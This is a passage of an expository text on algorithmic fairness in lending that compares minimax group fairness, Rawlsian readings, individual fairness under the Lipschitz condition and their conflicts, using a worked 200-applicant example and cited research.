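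Diana and colleagues point out that minimising the highest false positive rate by itself is pointless. A lender who refuses everybody, for example, has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Including the outcome in the definition of a group solves this problem, because the lender can't neglect either kind of mistake if repayers and defaulters count as separate groups.

However, minimax fairness can have the odd result of favouring applicants who are less likely to repay. With four such groups in the running example and group membership visible, the lowest possible maximum is 27.1%. To reach it, the lender gives people in B with thin files, who have a 30% chance of repaying, a 57% chance of a loan. To keep A's defaulters within the same limit, it can give people in A with thin files, who have an 80% chance of repaying, at most a 47% chance of a loan.

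### What a member of the worst-off group gets

Minimax fairness guarantees each group only that its average error won't exceed *V*, the minimax value, though another rule might give that group a lower error. It doesn't guarantee anything about how errors are distributed within the group. Under the baseline, 12 of B's 18 errors are refusals of people with thin files who would have repaid. Each of those people is certain to get a wrong decision, even though no rule would have given their group a lower error rate.

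Minimax fairness can guarantee almost nothing to members of other groups. Suppose the lender also serves a group C, whose members all have a 50% chance of repaying. Half of the decisions about C will be wrong on average whatever the lender does, so the highest group error rate can't be lower than 50%. The lender could then toss a coin for everyone in A and B and still satisfy the minimax criterion. Adding the Pareto condition would forbid this.

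The lender must also estimate each group's error from a sample. Diana and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, the error measured on *n* members of a group differs from the true error by at most a constant times

√[(log(1/δ) + *d* log *n*) / *n*],

where *d* is the VC dimension of the set of models. So reducing the uncertainty to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many people, and the smallest group usually determines how reliable the whole guarantee is. For one person and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 1.7. Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so at *n* = 1 the bound is no help at all.

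Small samples also harm some groups more than others. Fallah and colleagues study a planner who wants a particular balance between two groups' errors and must estimate a linear model from limited data. Even if the planner's overall loss is only slightly higher than intended, one group's error can rise while the other's falls. If the relationship between the facts and the outcome differs greatly between the groups, the planner should collect similar amounts of data from each, even when one group matters more to the planner. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves more generally that, with finite data, no learning method can avoid unequal performance in every case, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists.

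### How Rawlsian is it?

Minimax fairness resembles John Rawls's difference principle, and computer scientists often cite him to support it. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) describes the group version as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Only the worst-served group counts, but within that group the lender adds up the errors regardless of who bears them.

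Rigobon prefers to minimise the largest loss of any individual. He thinks this is closer to Rawls's "original position", an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be. But in the running example, the individual version leads to a coin toss for everybody. People with the same file in the same group must get the same chance *q* of a loan, and some of them would repay while others would default. The repayers get the wrong decision with probability 1 − *q* and the defaulters with probability *q*. The larger of these probabilities is lowest when *q* = 1/2. The lender would have to ignore the files, and half of its decisions would be wrong.

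Rigobon recognises that such a strict rule neglects most of the population, and offers a compromise. If ℓ*ᵢ* is person *i*'s loss and there are *n* people, the designer minimises

(1/λ) log [ (1/*n*) Σ exp(λℓ*ᵢ*) ].

This is close to the average loss when λ is near zero, and it approaches the largest loss as λ grows. Suppose a person's loss is their chance of a wrong decision, and the rule can use group membership. In the running example, the best rule is then the baseline up to λ = 0.85. At λ = 2, people with thin files have an 85% chance of a loan in A and a 29% chance in B, while people with strong files still always get one and people with weak files never do. The 12 repayers in B whom the baseline refuses now have some chance of a loan, but the error rate rises to 15.8% in A and 22.6% in B.

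Rawls may not have sided with the individual version. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) argues that he meant the principle to apply to the total or average benefits of the least advantaged group, which includes more than the very worst-off people. So averaging within a group has some basis in Rawls. But his group contains only badly off people, whereas B is a category such as a race or sex, and it includes 20 people with strong files who all get loans.

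A more serious difference is that Rawls was concerned with the distribution of things like income and opportunity, not prediction errors. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) discusses a Rawlsian standard for a bank's algorithm, which is to make the marginalised group's financial position as good as possible. That could give a very different answer from minimising errors. A wealthy group whose repayment is hard to predict might have the highest error rate, and the minimax rule would give it priority over a poor group that the bank can classify easily.

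Rawls also applied his principles to the basic structure of society, such as its constitution, economy and system of property. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) uses this to question whether fairness in his sense can apply to an algorithm. Even if it can, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that following the principle locally isn't enough to make a society fair. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post, calls the belief that it is enough a fallacy of composition. Even if every bank, employer and hospital did its best for the group it serves worst, the people who are worst off overall might gain nothing. Minimax fairness may be a sensible rule for a single lender, but Rawls's theory doesn't give it much support.

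### Repairs

The simplest fix is to relax the objective. Diana and colleagues let the designer choose a limit γ and then find the most accurate rule under which no group's error exceeds it. Setting γ to the minimax value resolves ties by selecting, from all the minimax rules, one with the fewest errors overall. A higher γ allows greater accuracy. With group membership hidden and γ at 30%, the lender in the running example would approve thin files with 75% probability and make 47.5 errors instead of 48.2.

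The same method can control false positive rates without refusing, or releasing, everyone. On the COMPAS data, the most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in the worst-served group. Limiting every group's rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and reducing the rates to zero raised it to 0.44.

Leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced, compares two rules by their worst-served groups, then by their second-worst if those tie, and so on. Even with the unpredictable group C in the population, leximin would require the lender to reduce B's error to 18% and then A's to 13%. Ties can be common when the comparison is between individual cases. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) reports that 83% of the entries in a competition between search systems tied when judged only by their worst result, typically because every system fails completely on at least one query.

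Neither repair helps a group that the designer can't identify. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, whose users don't state their accent or ethnicity. People the system serves badly tend to leave, so it has less data about people like them and serves those of them who stay even worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences grew from round to round, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group was left.

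Hashimoto and colleagues train a model to do well on every population that the designer could make by reweighting the existing one, up to a certain distance. If a group makes up a share α of the users, the population consisting of that group alone is at most

*r* = (1/α − 1)²

away, on a measure called the chi-squared divergence. The worst loss over all populations within that distance is therefore an upper limit on the group's loss, whoever its members are. The designer needs to know only how small the smallest group might be. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, the method made minority users more satisfied than ordinary training did.

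The limit can be very loose. The baseline lender is wrong about 15.5% of all applicants, and *r* is 1 for groups that make up half the population. The method would then guarantee only that no such group has an error rate above 52%, when B's is 18%. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the limit is tighter when losses differ more between groups than within them, but here most of the variation is within groups. For smaller groups *r* must be larger, rising to 81 for a tenth of the population and 39,601 for one person in 200. When *r* is that large, the reweighted populations include one made up of a single person, so protecting them all means minimising the largest individual loss, which again leads the lender to toss a coin for everybody.

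The newest repair concerns groups that differ in how predictable they are. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, measure how much of the possible improvement each group gets. Let *R*₀ be a group's loss under some simple default rule, *R*\* its loss under the best rule for that group alone, and *R* its loss under the rule in question. Its relative improvement is

ρ = (*R*₀ − *R*) / (*R*₀ − *R*\*),

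and the designer maximises the lowest ρ. A group that is hard to predict no longer dominates just because its errors are high. If the default is among the available rules, no group ends up worse off than under the default, since choosing the default would give everyone a ρ of zero.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota. Knowing a worker's age improves predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white ones. One existing method minimises the largest absolute shortfall of any group from its own best rule. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and left white workers worse off than if the model had ignored age. Maximising the lowest relative improvement gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. The two groups' possible improvements were similar in size in only 27% of 400 such comparisons across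 all 50 states.

The method still averages within groups, and its result depends on the choice of default. In the running example with group membership hidden, lending to everyone is a natural default because slightly more than half of all applicants would repay. Under that default, A's error is 29% and B's is 66%, and the fairest rule approves thin files with a probability of 77%. A cautious lender might instead choose refusing everyone as the default, which would give errors of 71% for A and 34% for B and lower the approval probability to 24%.

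Rawls also had to choose a starting point, and according to Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, he measured people's gains from an equal division of goods, because gains measured from an unjust starting point would also be unjust. A lender has no equally obvious starting point, and the choice can more than triple the chance of a loan for someone with little credit history.

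## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

Individual fairness limits how differently a rule may treat any two people, based on how similar they are, whereas group and minimax fairness limit averages over many people.

### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues state the requirement as

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every two people *x* and *y*.

*M* is the decision rule, and *M*(*x*) is the lottery that person *x* faces, meaning the probability of each possible decision about *x*. The similarity metric *d* measures how different two people are for the task, and is 0 for people who count as alike. *D* measures how far apart two lotteries are. For any two people, the distance *D* between their lotteries can be no larger than the distance *d* between the people themselves. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition because it stops a function's output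 from changing faster than its input.

Dwork and colleagues consider two versions of *D*. The simpler one is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities for each decision. When the only decisions are a loan and a refusal, this equals the difference between their chances of a loan. If *x* has a 70% chance and *d*(*x*, *y*) is 0.1, *y*'s chance must be between 60% and 80%.

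The other version, which comes from differential privacy, compares probabilities by their ratio. At a distance of 0.1, no decision can be more than about 1.105 times as likely for one person as for the other. This version is much stricter when a decision is certain, because a lender who is sure to refuse one person can't give anyone at a finite distance from that person any chance of a loan. The baseline rule would therefore fail for every finite metric, so the running example uses the simpler version.

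Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than the decision-maker choosing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Their example is online advertising, where a tracking company sorted web users into 66 categories and Capital One used these to choose which credit card to show each visitor. In their scheme, the tracking company, which holds the data, would sort users under the fairness condition. Capital One would supply only a loss function that rates how bad it would be for Capital One to have each user in each category.

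### The best rule under the condition

Many rules satisfy the condition, so the decision-maker looks for the one with the lowest expected loss. Write *μₓ*(*a*) for the probability that person *x* gets decision *a*, and *L*(*x*, *a*) for the loss from that decision. The task is to minimise the average over all people of

Σₐ *μₓ*(*a*) *L*(*x*, *a*),

subject to *D*(*μₓ*, *μᵧ*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, with each person's probabilities adding up to 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve efficiently. For 200 applicants there are 19,900 pairs, each with its own constraint.

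Suppose the metric for the running example is twice the difference between two applicants' chances of repaying, capped at 1. Two strong files then count as alike even if the applicants belong to different groups, and so do two weak files.

| Distance | Strong | Thin, in A | Thin, in B | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin, in A | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thin, in B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
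| Weak | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The baseline lends to everyone in the first two rows and refuses everyone in the last two. Whenever it treats two people differently, the distance between them is 1, so the baseline satisfies individual fairness. The 12 people in B with thin files who would have repaid have no grounds for complaint under this metric, even when compared with people in A who have the same type of file.

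If the lender can't see group membership, the most accurate rule approves every thin file and refuses every weak one. That rule fails, because people in B with thin files are only 0.4 away from people with weak files, but their chance of a loan is 100 percentage points higher. The most accurate rule that passes without using group membership gives everyone with a thin file an 80% chance and everyone with a weak file a 40% chance. It makes about 67 errors, compared with 31 for the baseline.

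Now suppose the regulator doesn't double the difference, so that the distance between two applicants is just the difference between their chances of repaying. The baseline fails, because the thin files in A and B are only 0.5 apart. Let *s*, *a*, *b* and *w* be the chances of a loan with a strong file, a thin file in A, a thin file in B and a weak file. The expected number of errors is

105 − 56*s* − 18*a* + 16*b* + 48*w*,

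and the constraints that matter are *s* − *a* ≤ 0.1, *a* − *b* ≤ 0.5 and *b* − *w* ≤ 0.2. The lender does best by making each gap as wide as the metric allows. Raising all four chances together by one percentage point then removes 0.1 errors, so the lender raises them until strong files reach 100%. The solution is *s* = 1, *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.2, with 48.8 errors.

This solution needs lotteries. Without them, each applicant's chance of a loan is either 0 or 1, so the lender can treat two people differently only if they are at least 1 apart. The largest distance under this metric is 0.8, so the lender would have to make the same decision for everyone. Lending to all 200 applicants would be better than lending to none, and would make 95 errors.

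### Cutoffs

Ben-David and colleagues point out that if people's features form a connected space, such as all incomes between two limits, a rule without lotteries can satisfy the condition only by treating everyone the same. If one applicant gets a loan and another doesn't, they can be linked by a series of applicants who each differ very slightly from the last. The decision must change somewhere in that series, and there two almost identical people get opposite answers. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites Johnson and Jordan's observation that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

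A lottery can replace the sharp cutoff with a gradual change. With the doubled metric, the lender could refuse everyone whose chance of repaying is below 25%, lend to everyone above 75%, and raise the chance of a loan steadily in between. If applicants' chances of repaying were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this would raise the error rate only from 25% to about 27%, because the lottery mostly affects people the lender was already unsure about.

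Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study cutoffs when applicants can make an effort to improve their features. Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 700, and a loan is worth the effort of gaining up to 20 points. Someone with 680 makes the effort and gets the loan, while someone with 679 does nothing and is refused. The outcome jumps between 679 and 680, and so does the amount of effort people make. Zuo and Khalili prove that any fixed cutoff within the relevant range causes both jumps, provided the score changes fast enough as people's features change.

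To fix this, they draw the cutoff at random from a range, without concentrating too much probability on any part of it. If the cutoff were equally likely to fall anywhere between 680 and 740, one extra point could change an applicant's chance by at most 1/60. They divide the range into small intervals and use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution of cutoffs that meets that limit on concentration.

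Increasing individual fairness reduced accuracy much more on one of the two datasets than on the other. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, and unfairness is the largest ratio, across pairs of people, of the difference in their chances to the distance between their features. On American credit scores, the ratio fell from 4.4 to 0.1 and the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. In predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, reducing the ratio from 3.2 to 0.56 lowered the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.59. At that setting, the gap between racial groups' acceptance rates in the law data rose from 44 to 48 percentage points, but it fell to 35 at the strictest setting.

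Zuo and Khalili measure similarity by the ordinary geometric distance between people's features, which avoids the question of which differences ought to count. In the credit data, the features were a score and the person's race, so two people with the same score but different races counted as dissimilar.

### What the condition permits

The condition only guarantees that similar people have similar chances of a loan. Under the undoubled metric, each person in B with a thin file has a 40% chance of a loan, so two of them will get opposite decisions 48% of the time. The one who is refused has no complaint under the condition, even though an identical applicant got a loan.

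The condition also sets no minimum for anyone's chances. Dwork and colleagues note that a rule which gives everyone the same lottery always passes, so refusing everybody is fair in this sense. A less extreme case can arise when the lender minimises its losses. Without the condition, the cautious lender, for whom a bad loan costs about four and a half times as much as a missed good one, lends only to people with strong files. With the condition and the undoubled metric, its losses are lowest when it gives those people a 60% chance, people in A with thin files a 50% chance and everyone else none. People in B with thin files still have no chance. The gap between them and people with strong files has narrowed from 100 points to 60 only because people with strong files lost out.

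The condition also doesn't require a lender to treat different people differently, or to favour the better risks. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) examines how someone can change a fair rule's scores without increasing the difference between any two people's scores. One way is to reflect them, which here means lending to everyone the baseline rule refused and refusing everyone else. The difference between any two people's chances of a loan stays the same, so the reversed rule also meets the condition, even though it makes 169 errors out of 200.

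Räz's "folding attack" reverses only part of the scale and can target a group. Starting from applicants' chances of repaying, a hostile lender could fold the scale between 0.1 and 0.3 and then add 0.1 to everything, with these results:

| File | Chance of repaying | Chance of a loan after folding |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 60% |
| Thin, in A | 80% | 50% |
| Thin, in B | 30% | 0% |
| Weak | 10% | 20% |

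Any two people's chances of a loan differ by no more than their chances of repaying do, so the rule passes even under the undoubled metric. But within group B, people with thin files are now less likely to get a loan than people with weak files, who are worse risks. The lender could later cite the resulting defaults against the group. Dwork and colleagues thought their condition prevented such self-fulfilling prophecies. It doesn't prevent this one, but it does prevent the most extreme ones, where a lender refuses strong files and accepts weak ones from the same group while still treating the other group sensibly.

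Folding brings people on either side of the fold closer together, and here it raises the number of errors from 48.8 to 72. Räz accepts that an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker cares enough about harming the group. This condition offers little reassurance, because Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose the loss function, and the linear program would optimize for whatever preference the function contained.

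A simpler attack works when the condition applies only to scores, which the lender then compares with a cutoff. Subtracting 0.35 from every applicant's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. With the cutoff still at 0.5, people in A with thin files fall from 0.8 to 0.45 and lose their loans, while nobody else's decision changes. This can't happen in the original framework, because *D* compares the probabilities of final decisions. Räz's version of *D* compares the scores, as many practical systems would.

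### Choosing the distances

Every rule is fair under some metric. If *d* is 1 for every two different people, no two people's chances can differ by more than the metric allows. Räz proves that every rule then passes, as long as the data contain something that identifies each person, such as a fingerprint or a photograph. At the other extreme, if *d* is 0 for every two people, only rules that treat everyone the same pass.

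Someone who already has a decision rule could also define the distance between two people as the difference in how the rule treats them. According to Ben-David and colleagues, researchers often do something close to this by measuring similarity with the output layer of the model they are checking, which tends to justify the model's decisions after the fact instead of testing them. Ben-David and colleagues say the Lipschitz condition "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to whoever chooses the metric.

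Even with a sensible metric, someone still has to choose the multiplier. In the running example, 2 is the smallest multiplier that lets the baseline pass, but the files give no reason to prefer 2 to 1. Moving from 2 to 1 raises the lender's mistakes from 31 to about 49, and raises the chance of a loan for someone in B with a thin file from zero to 40%.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues against defining fairness as similar treatment, and against relying on the Lipschitz condition alone. His counterexamples are a college that rejects every applicant and a court that takes fair risk scores and raises them all by the same large amount for no reason. Both treat similar people similarly, but the people affected can rightly complain of unfairness. Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best necessary for fairness, not sufficient.

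One reply is that these people suffer some other wrong, such as injustice. Broome would say something similar, since on his theory it is perfectly fair to give a good to nobody. Fleisher answers that some theories identify justice with fairness, and that under others, treatment is fair only if the decision-maker can justify it to the person. He adds that nobody would correct a rejected student who called the blanket rejection unfair. The theories he cites are as disputed as Broome's, but his final point doesn't depend on them. If "fair" rules can be plainly impermissible, a lender has to check for more than fairness in this sense.

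Fleisher next argues that using the condition to define fairness is circular. Applying the condition requires a metric, and building the metric requires deciding which differences between people it is fair to count. The idea of similarity doesn't settle that, so the condition presupposes judgements about fairness and can't define it. Fleisher compares two universities whose admissions systems both use race. One system copies past admissions decisions that favoured white applicants, and its preference for them predicts success because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Either system would satisfy the condition under a suitable metric, so only a moral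 judgement about the two uses of race can distinguish them.

Defenders can reply that the metric is still a useful way to collect such judgements, and that the condition can then be used to find decisions inconsistent with them. Fleisher agrees, but he objects to calling the result a definition. Dwork and colleagues had already said that society would have to agree on the metric. The argument leaves the condition with a more limited use, which is checking a rule against moral views that somebody else has supplied.

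Fleisher also doubts that the views can always be put into numbers. Suppose an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the test. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee might reasonably remain undecided, even though Claire is now a slightly better candidate than before. If the two had been equal, the extra 20 points would have broken the tie. Fleisher concludes that the committee's values have no common scale.

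He turns this into a contradiction by adding an ideal applicant, Alice. Because the committee is undecided between Bridget and Claire both before and after the retake, the two must be equally far from Alice each time. But Claire has improved, so she must have moved closer to Alice, while Bridget has stayed where she was. No set of distances can satisfy all these requirements. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, but this would put weaker limits on treatment and would still rank Claire's two applications as tied. He thinks group criteria avoid the problem because they require only a record of each person's group.

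The contradiction arises only if distance from Alice measures merit, and a similarity metric needn't measure that. Dwork and colleagues remark that a credit score is easily read as a measure of merit because it has a single dimension, whereas a metric with several attributes may not be read that way. The committee could put Bridget and Claire 0.1 apart, and Claire's two applications 0.01 apart, without ranking anyone. But if charity and science have no common scale, the committee has no clear reason to put Bridget and Claire 0.1 apart rather than 0.3, and that number limits how differently it may treat them.

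Finally, Fleisher objects to learning the metric from human judges. Averaging many judgements removes random errors, but not errors that the judges share. Psychologists have found widespread biases about race and gender, which people often don't know they have. If ten judges all overstate the distance between black and white applicants by 0.2, so will their average. Fleisher points out that moral philosophers have the same trouble with their intuitions, and respond by testing them against principles and other evidence. He recommends doing the same here by using group criteria alongside the metric, since a bias that is invisible in any single comparison may show up in the totals.

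### Asking people for the metric

Human judgement is still the most obvious source for a metric. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could supply distances between people in the same group, but think that comparisons across groups may need human insight. They also point to existing measures, such as a system that helps doctors diagnose heart patients by finding similar patients. Fleisher replies that a measure built for medicine is unlikely to contain the moral judgements that fairness requires.

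Experts are expensive, and even 200 people make 19,900 pairs to judge. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) therefore shows how to build an approximate metric from a limited number of questions to "human fairness arbiters". Apart from small errors, this metric never places two people further apart than the arbiters would. Underestimating distances is safe because a rule that passes with shorter distances also passes with the true ones, but it can reduce accuracy. In the running example, if the true metric were the doubled one and the lender had learned only the undoubled one, the lender would make about 18 unnecessary mistakes.

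The approximation can also reverse comparisons. All the arbiters might agree that Ann is more like Beth than like Cara, while the learned metric puts Ann closer to Cara. Ilvento explains that this can happen when asking fewer questions means preserving the distances less exactly. Ilvento also finds that it isn't straightforward to prevent this by adding a requirement that dissimilar people be treated dissimilarly.

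Gillen and colleagues require less of the judge, who only points out violations as they happen, according to Kearns and colleagues' work on average individual fairness. The system quickly approaches the best fair rule, but only if the judge's sense of similarity belongs to a family of metrics that the designers assumed at the start.

### Fairness for most pairs

Even when the metric is known, the linear program covers only the people in it, and a lender also needs a rule for next year's applicants. Rothblum and Yona relax the condition to hold only approximately and for most pairs. Kearns and colleagues credit them with showing that a rule that passes this weaker test on a sample will also pass it on new people.

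The exempt pairs could all involve the same person. Each of the 200 applicants appears in 199 of the 19,900 pairs, which is exactly 1%, so a rule could satisfy the condition for the other 99% and still treat one applicant in any way at all.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, relax the condition differently, for use when the metric is too complicated to learn. They start with a list of "comparison sets", each containing many pairs of people. For every set, the average difference in treatment must be no more than the average distance plus a small tolerance τ. The learner needs only noisy estimates of the distance for a random sample of pairs.

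Broad comparisons give little protection. If the only set on the list pairs everyone in A with everyone in B, the average distance under the doubled metric is 0.724. The lender could approve everyone in A, including those with weak files, and 28 people in B with weak files, while refusing everyone in B with a strong file. The average difference would be 0.72, so the rule would pass. Adding a set that compares strong files in A with strong files in B would rule this out, because the average distance between them is 0.

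Kim and colleagues therefore want a long and varied list of sets. They show that the number of sampled pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, though it doubles if the smallest set becomes half as common. When a set contains mostly similar pairs, the limit on the average difference in treatment also protects many of the individual pairs. For example, if the average distance is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, the difference in treatment exceeds the permitted difference by no more than 0.2 for at least three-quarters of the pairs. But nobody can tell from this guarantee whether their own pair is among the rest.

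### Doing without a metric

Joseph and colleagues introduced meritocratic fairness, which replaces distances with a ranking and requires that nobody have a better chance of being accepted than someone more qualified. If "more qualified" means more likely to repay, the baseline meets this requirement, and the reversed and folded rules both violate it. Räz suggests adding a requirement of this kind to the Lipschitz condition to exclude such rules. The ranking alone allows sharp cutoffs, since a lender may accept someone with a 51% chance of repaying and refuse someone with a 49% chance. A lender that refuses everybody satisfies both the ranking requirement and the Lipschitz condition.

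The demand becomes far stronger if "qualified" means people who would actually repay. Every repayer must then have at least as good a chance of a loan as every defaulter. Weak, strong and thin files each include some repayers and some defaulters, so each kind of file needs at least as good a chance as the others. The lender must therefore give everyone the same chance. Kearns and colleagues say that such a guarantee can allow something more useful only under strong assumptions about the data.

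Fleisher objects to merit itself as a standard, because oppression affects who gets the chance to become qualified. A rule that follows merit faithfully may therefore reproduce the disadvantages that fairness research is meant to reduce.

Average individual fairness compares people's error rates over many decisions and needs neither distances nor a ranking. Kearns and colleagues train a system to satisfy it through a game like the one for subgroups, but with a weight for each person. An auditor changes the weights of people whose error rates are too far from the common level, and a learner then solves every task again using those weights. The system keeps each round's weights and reuses them for new tasks, which extends the guarantee beyond the decisions in the training data.

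By the paper's bounds, halving the permitted spread in error rates takes about 16 times as many tasks and 64 times as many people, if the other settings stay the same. The experiment used 200 American neighbourhoods in place of people, and the tasks were to predict 50 different facts about each from census data. Narrowing the spread raised the average error, though by less than mixing in random decisions would have. On 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new tasks, both the error and the spread were larger than in training, but stricter settings still gave fairer results. This is encouraging, but the experiment had too little data for the theory's guarantees to apply, so the evidence rests on one small test.

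Equal error rates also don't show which errors a person suffers. If one of the tasks is choosing adverts and another is granting mortgages, a wrongly refused mortgage counts the same as an irrelevant advert. Two people could therefore have identical error rates even though only one of them was wrongly refused a mortgage.

Räz goes furthest in abandoning formulas. Under what he calls Leibniz fairness, the decision-maker would choose the right lottery for each person separately, after weighing merit, group membership and every other relevant consideration. The resulting list fixes everybody's chances, so it leaves nothing to manipulate. But it provides no way to judge other rules, and each new applicant could change what the decision-maker thinks is right for the people already on the list.

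## Where the three criteria conflict

Individual fairness limits the difference between any two people's chances, so it also limits the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. Dwork and colleagues worked out exactly how large that difference can get.

### The largest gap that individual fairness allows

The answer depends on how much group A's members differ from group B's, measured by the earthmover distance. Each group is like a pile of earth of weight 1, spread over the kinds of people in it. Turning A's pile into B's means moving earth between kinds of people. Moving a share *h* from kind *x* to kind *y* takes *h* × *d*(*x*, *y*) units of work, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed.

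Under the doubled metric from the previous section, the distance between two applicants is twice the difference between their chances of repaying, capped at 1. In A, 80% of applicants have strong or thin files. In B, only the 20% with strong files are close to them, and everyone else is at distance 1. Matching A's distribution to B's therefore requires moving 60% of A a distance of 1. The other 40% can stay where it is, because B also has strong and weak files. The earthmover distance is 0.6.

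The theorem is that this number equals the largest acceptance gap that any rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition can produce. Half of the proof is short. Let *m*(*x*) be person *x*'s chance of a loan, and let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the share that some plan moves from *x* in A to *y* in B. The plan uses up all of A and fills all of B, so the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is

Σ *h*(*x*, *y*) [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*y*)] ≤ Σ *h*(*x*, *y*) *d*(*x*, *y*).

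The inequality holds because the condition limits each bracket to *d*(*x*, *y*). The right-hand side is the cost of the plan, so the gap can't exceed the lowest cost of any plan.

The other half shows that some rule reaches the limit. Finding the individually fair rule with the largest gap is a linear program. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, and the dual of this one is the search for the plan with the smallest total distance. The argument ignores the requirement that a chance can't exceed 1, but the result still holds if no distance exceeds 1, because we can subtract the same amount from everybody's chance so that the lowest becomes 0. This leaves the gap unchanged and puts the highest chance at 1 or below. Without the cap on the metric, the earthmover distance in the example would be 0.74, but the largest possible gap would still be 0.6.

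The baseline rule accepts 80% of A and 20% of B. It satisfies individual fairness, and its 60-point gap is the largest that individual fairness allows. Under the undoubled metric, the earthmover distance is 0.37, which here equals the difference between the groups' base rates. The most accurate rule under that metric accepts 81% of A and 44% of B, and its 37-point gap is also the largest allowed.

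The theorem also covers rules with more than two possible decisions. For the stricter version of the condition, which compares probabilities by their ratio, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit, but Dwork and colleagues do not determine the exact maximum.

### Four rules for the same 200 people

The table compares the baseline with three rules from earlier sections: the minimax rule for a lender who can't see group membership, the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds, and the most accurate rule that satisfies positive-rate parity. The test of individual fairness uses the doubled metric.

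| Rule | Error rate (A / B) | Acceptance rate (A / B) | Chance of a loan with a thin file (A / B) | Criteria it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13% / 18% | 80% / 20% | 100% / 0% | Individual fairness; minimax fairness if the lender sees group membership |
| Minimax, group hidden | 24.1% / 24.1% | 61% / 35% | 38% / 38% | Minimax fairness among rules that ignore group membership |
| Equalised odds | 29.5% / 24% | 52% / 35% | 8% / 38% | Equalised odds |
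| Positive-rate parity | 25% / 34% | 60% / 60% | 33% / 100% | Positive-rate parity |

All four rules accept every strong file and refuse every weak one, so they differ only in how they treat thin files. Only the baseline satisfies individual fairness, and it fails both group tests. The other three break the Lipschitz condition between A's thin files and strong files. These are only 0.2 apart, so A's thin files need at least an 80% chance of a loan when strong files are always accepted. The parity rule also accepts all of B's thin files, which puts them 100 percentage points above weak files at a distance of only 0.4. In total, the parity rule breaks the condition for 4,500 of the 19,900 pairs of applicants.

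This result depends on the multiplier in the metric. Under the undoubled metric, none of the four rules passes.

Both group-fair rules give people with thin files a better chance in B, where 30% of them would repay, than in A, where 80% would. The Lipschitz condition allows this reversal because the two kinds of applicant are at distance 1, so the lender may treat them as differently as it likes, but meritocratic fairness forbids it.

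Group B has 12 people with thin files who would repay. None of them gets a loan under the baseline, between four and five do on average under each of the minimax and equalised-odds rules, and all 12 do under the parity rule. All 24 such people in A get loans under the baseline, but only about 9 do under the minimax rule, 2 under the equalised-odds rule and 8 under the parity rule. Six people with weak files would also repay, two in A and four in B, but none of them gets a loan under any of the four rules.

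Minimax fairness and individual fairness conflict only when the lender can't see group membership. Individual fairness then requires the approval rate for thin files to be within 20 percentage points of the rate for strong files, because of group A, and within 40 points of the rate for weak files, because of group B. Within these limits, the lender minimizes the worst-served group's error rate by approving 72% of strong files, 52% of thin files and 12% of weak files. Both groups then have an error rate of 34.7%, compared with 24.1% when the lender ignores individual fairness.

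### Asking for parity and similarity at once

A lender can always satisfy both parity and the Lipschitz condition by treating everyone alike, but requiring both can reduce accuracy. To show by how much, the next table gives the most accurate individually fair rule, under the doubled metric, for different limits on the acceptance gap.

| Largest gap allowed | Strong | Thin, in A | Thin, in B | Weak | Errors |
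|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 31 |
| 38 points | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 41 |
| 2 points | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 79 |
| None | 97% | 77% | 100% | 60% | 82 |

The first 22 points add ten errors, and the remaining 38 add about 41. Up to that point, the lender can use the slack in the metric. Afterwards, it can't raise the chances of B's applicants with thin files without also lending to more people with weak files in both groups. Parity alone would result in 59 errors, and lending to all 200 applicants would result in 95. The rule in the last row satisfies both criteria, but it guarantees loans to people who will probably default and gives people with strong files a slightly smaller chance of getting one.

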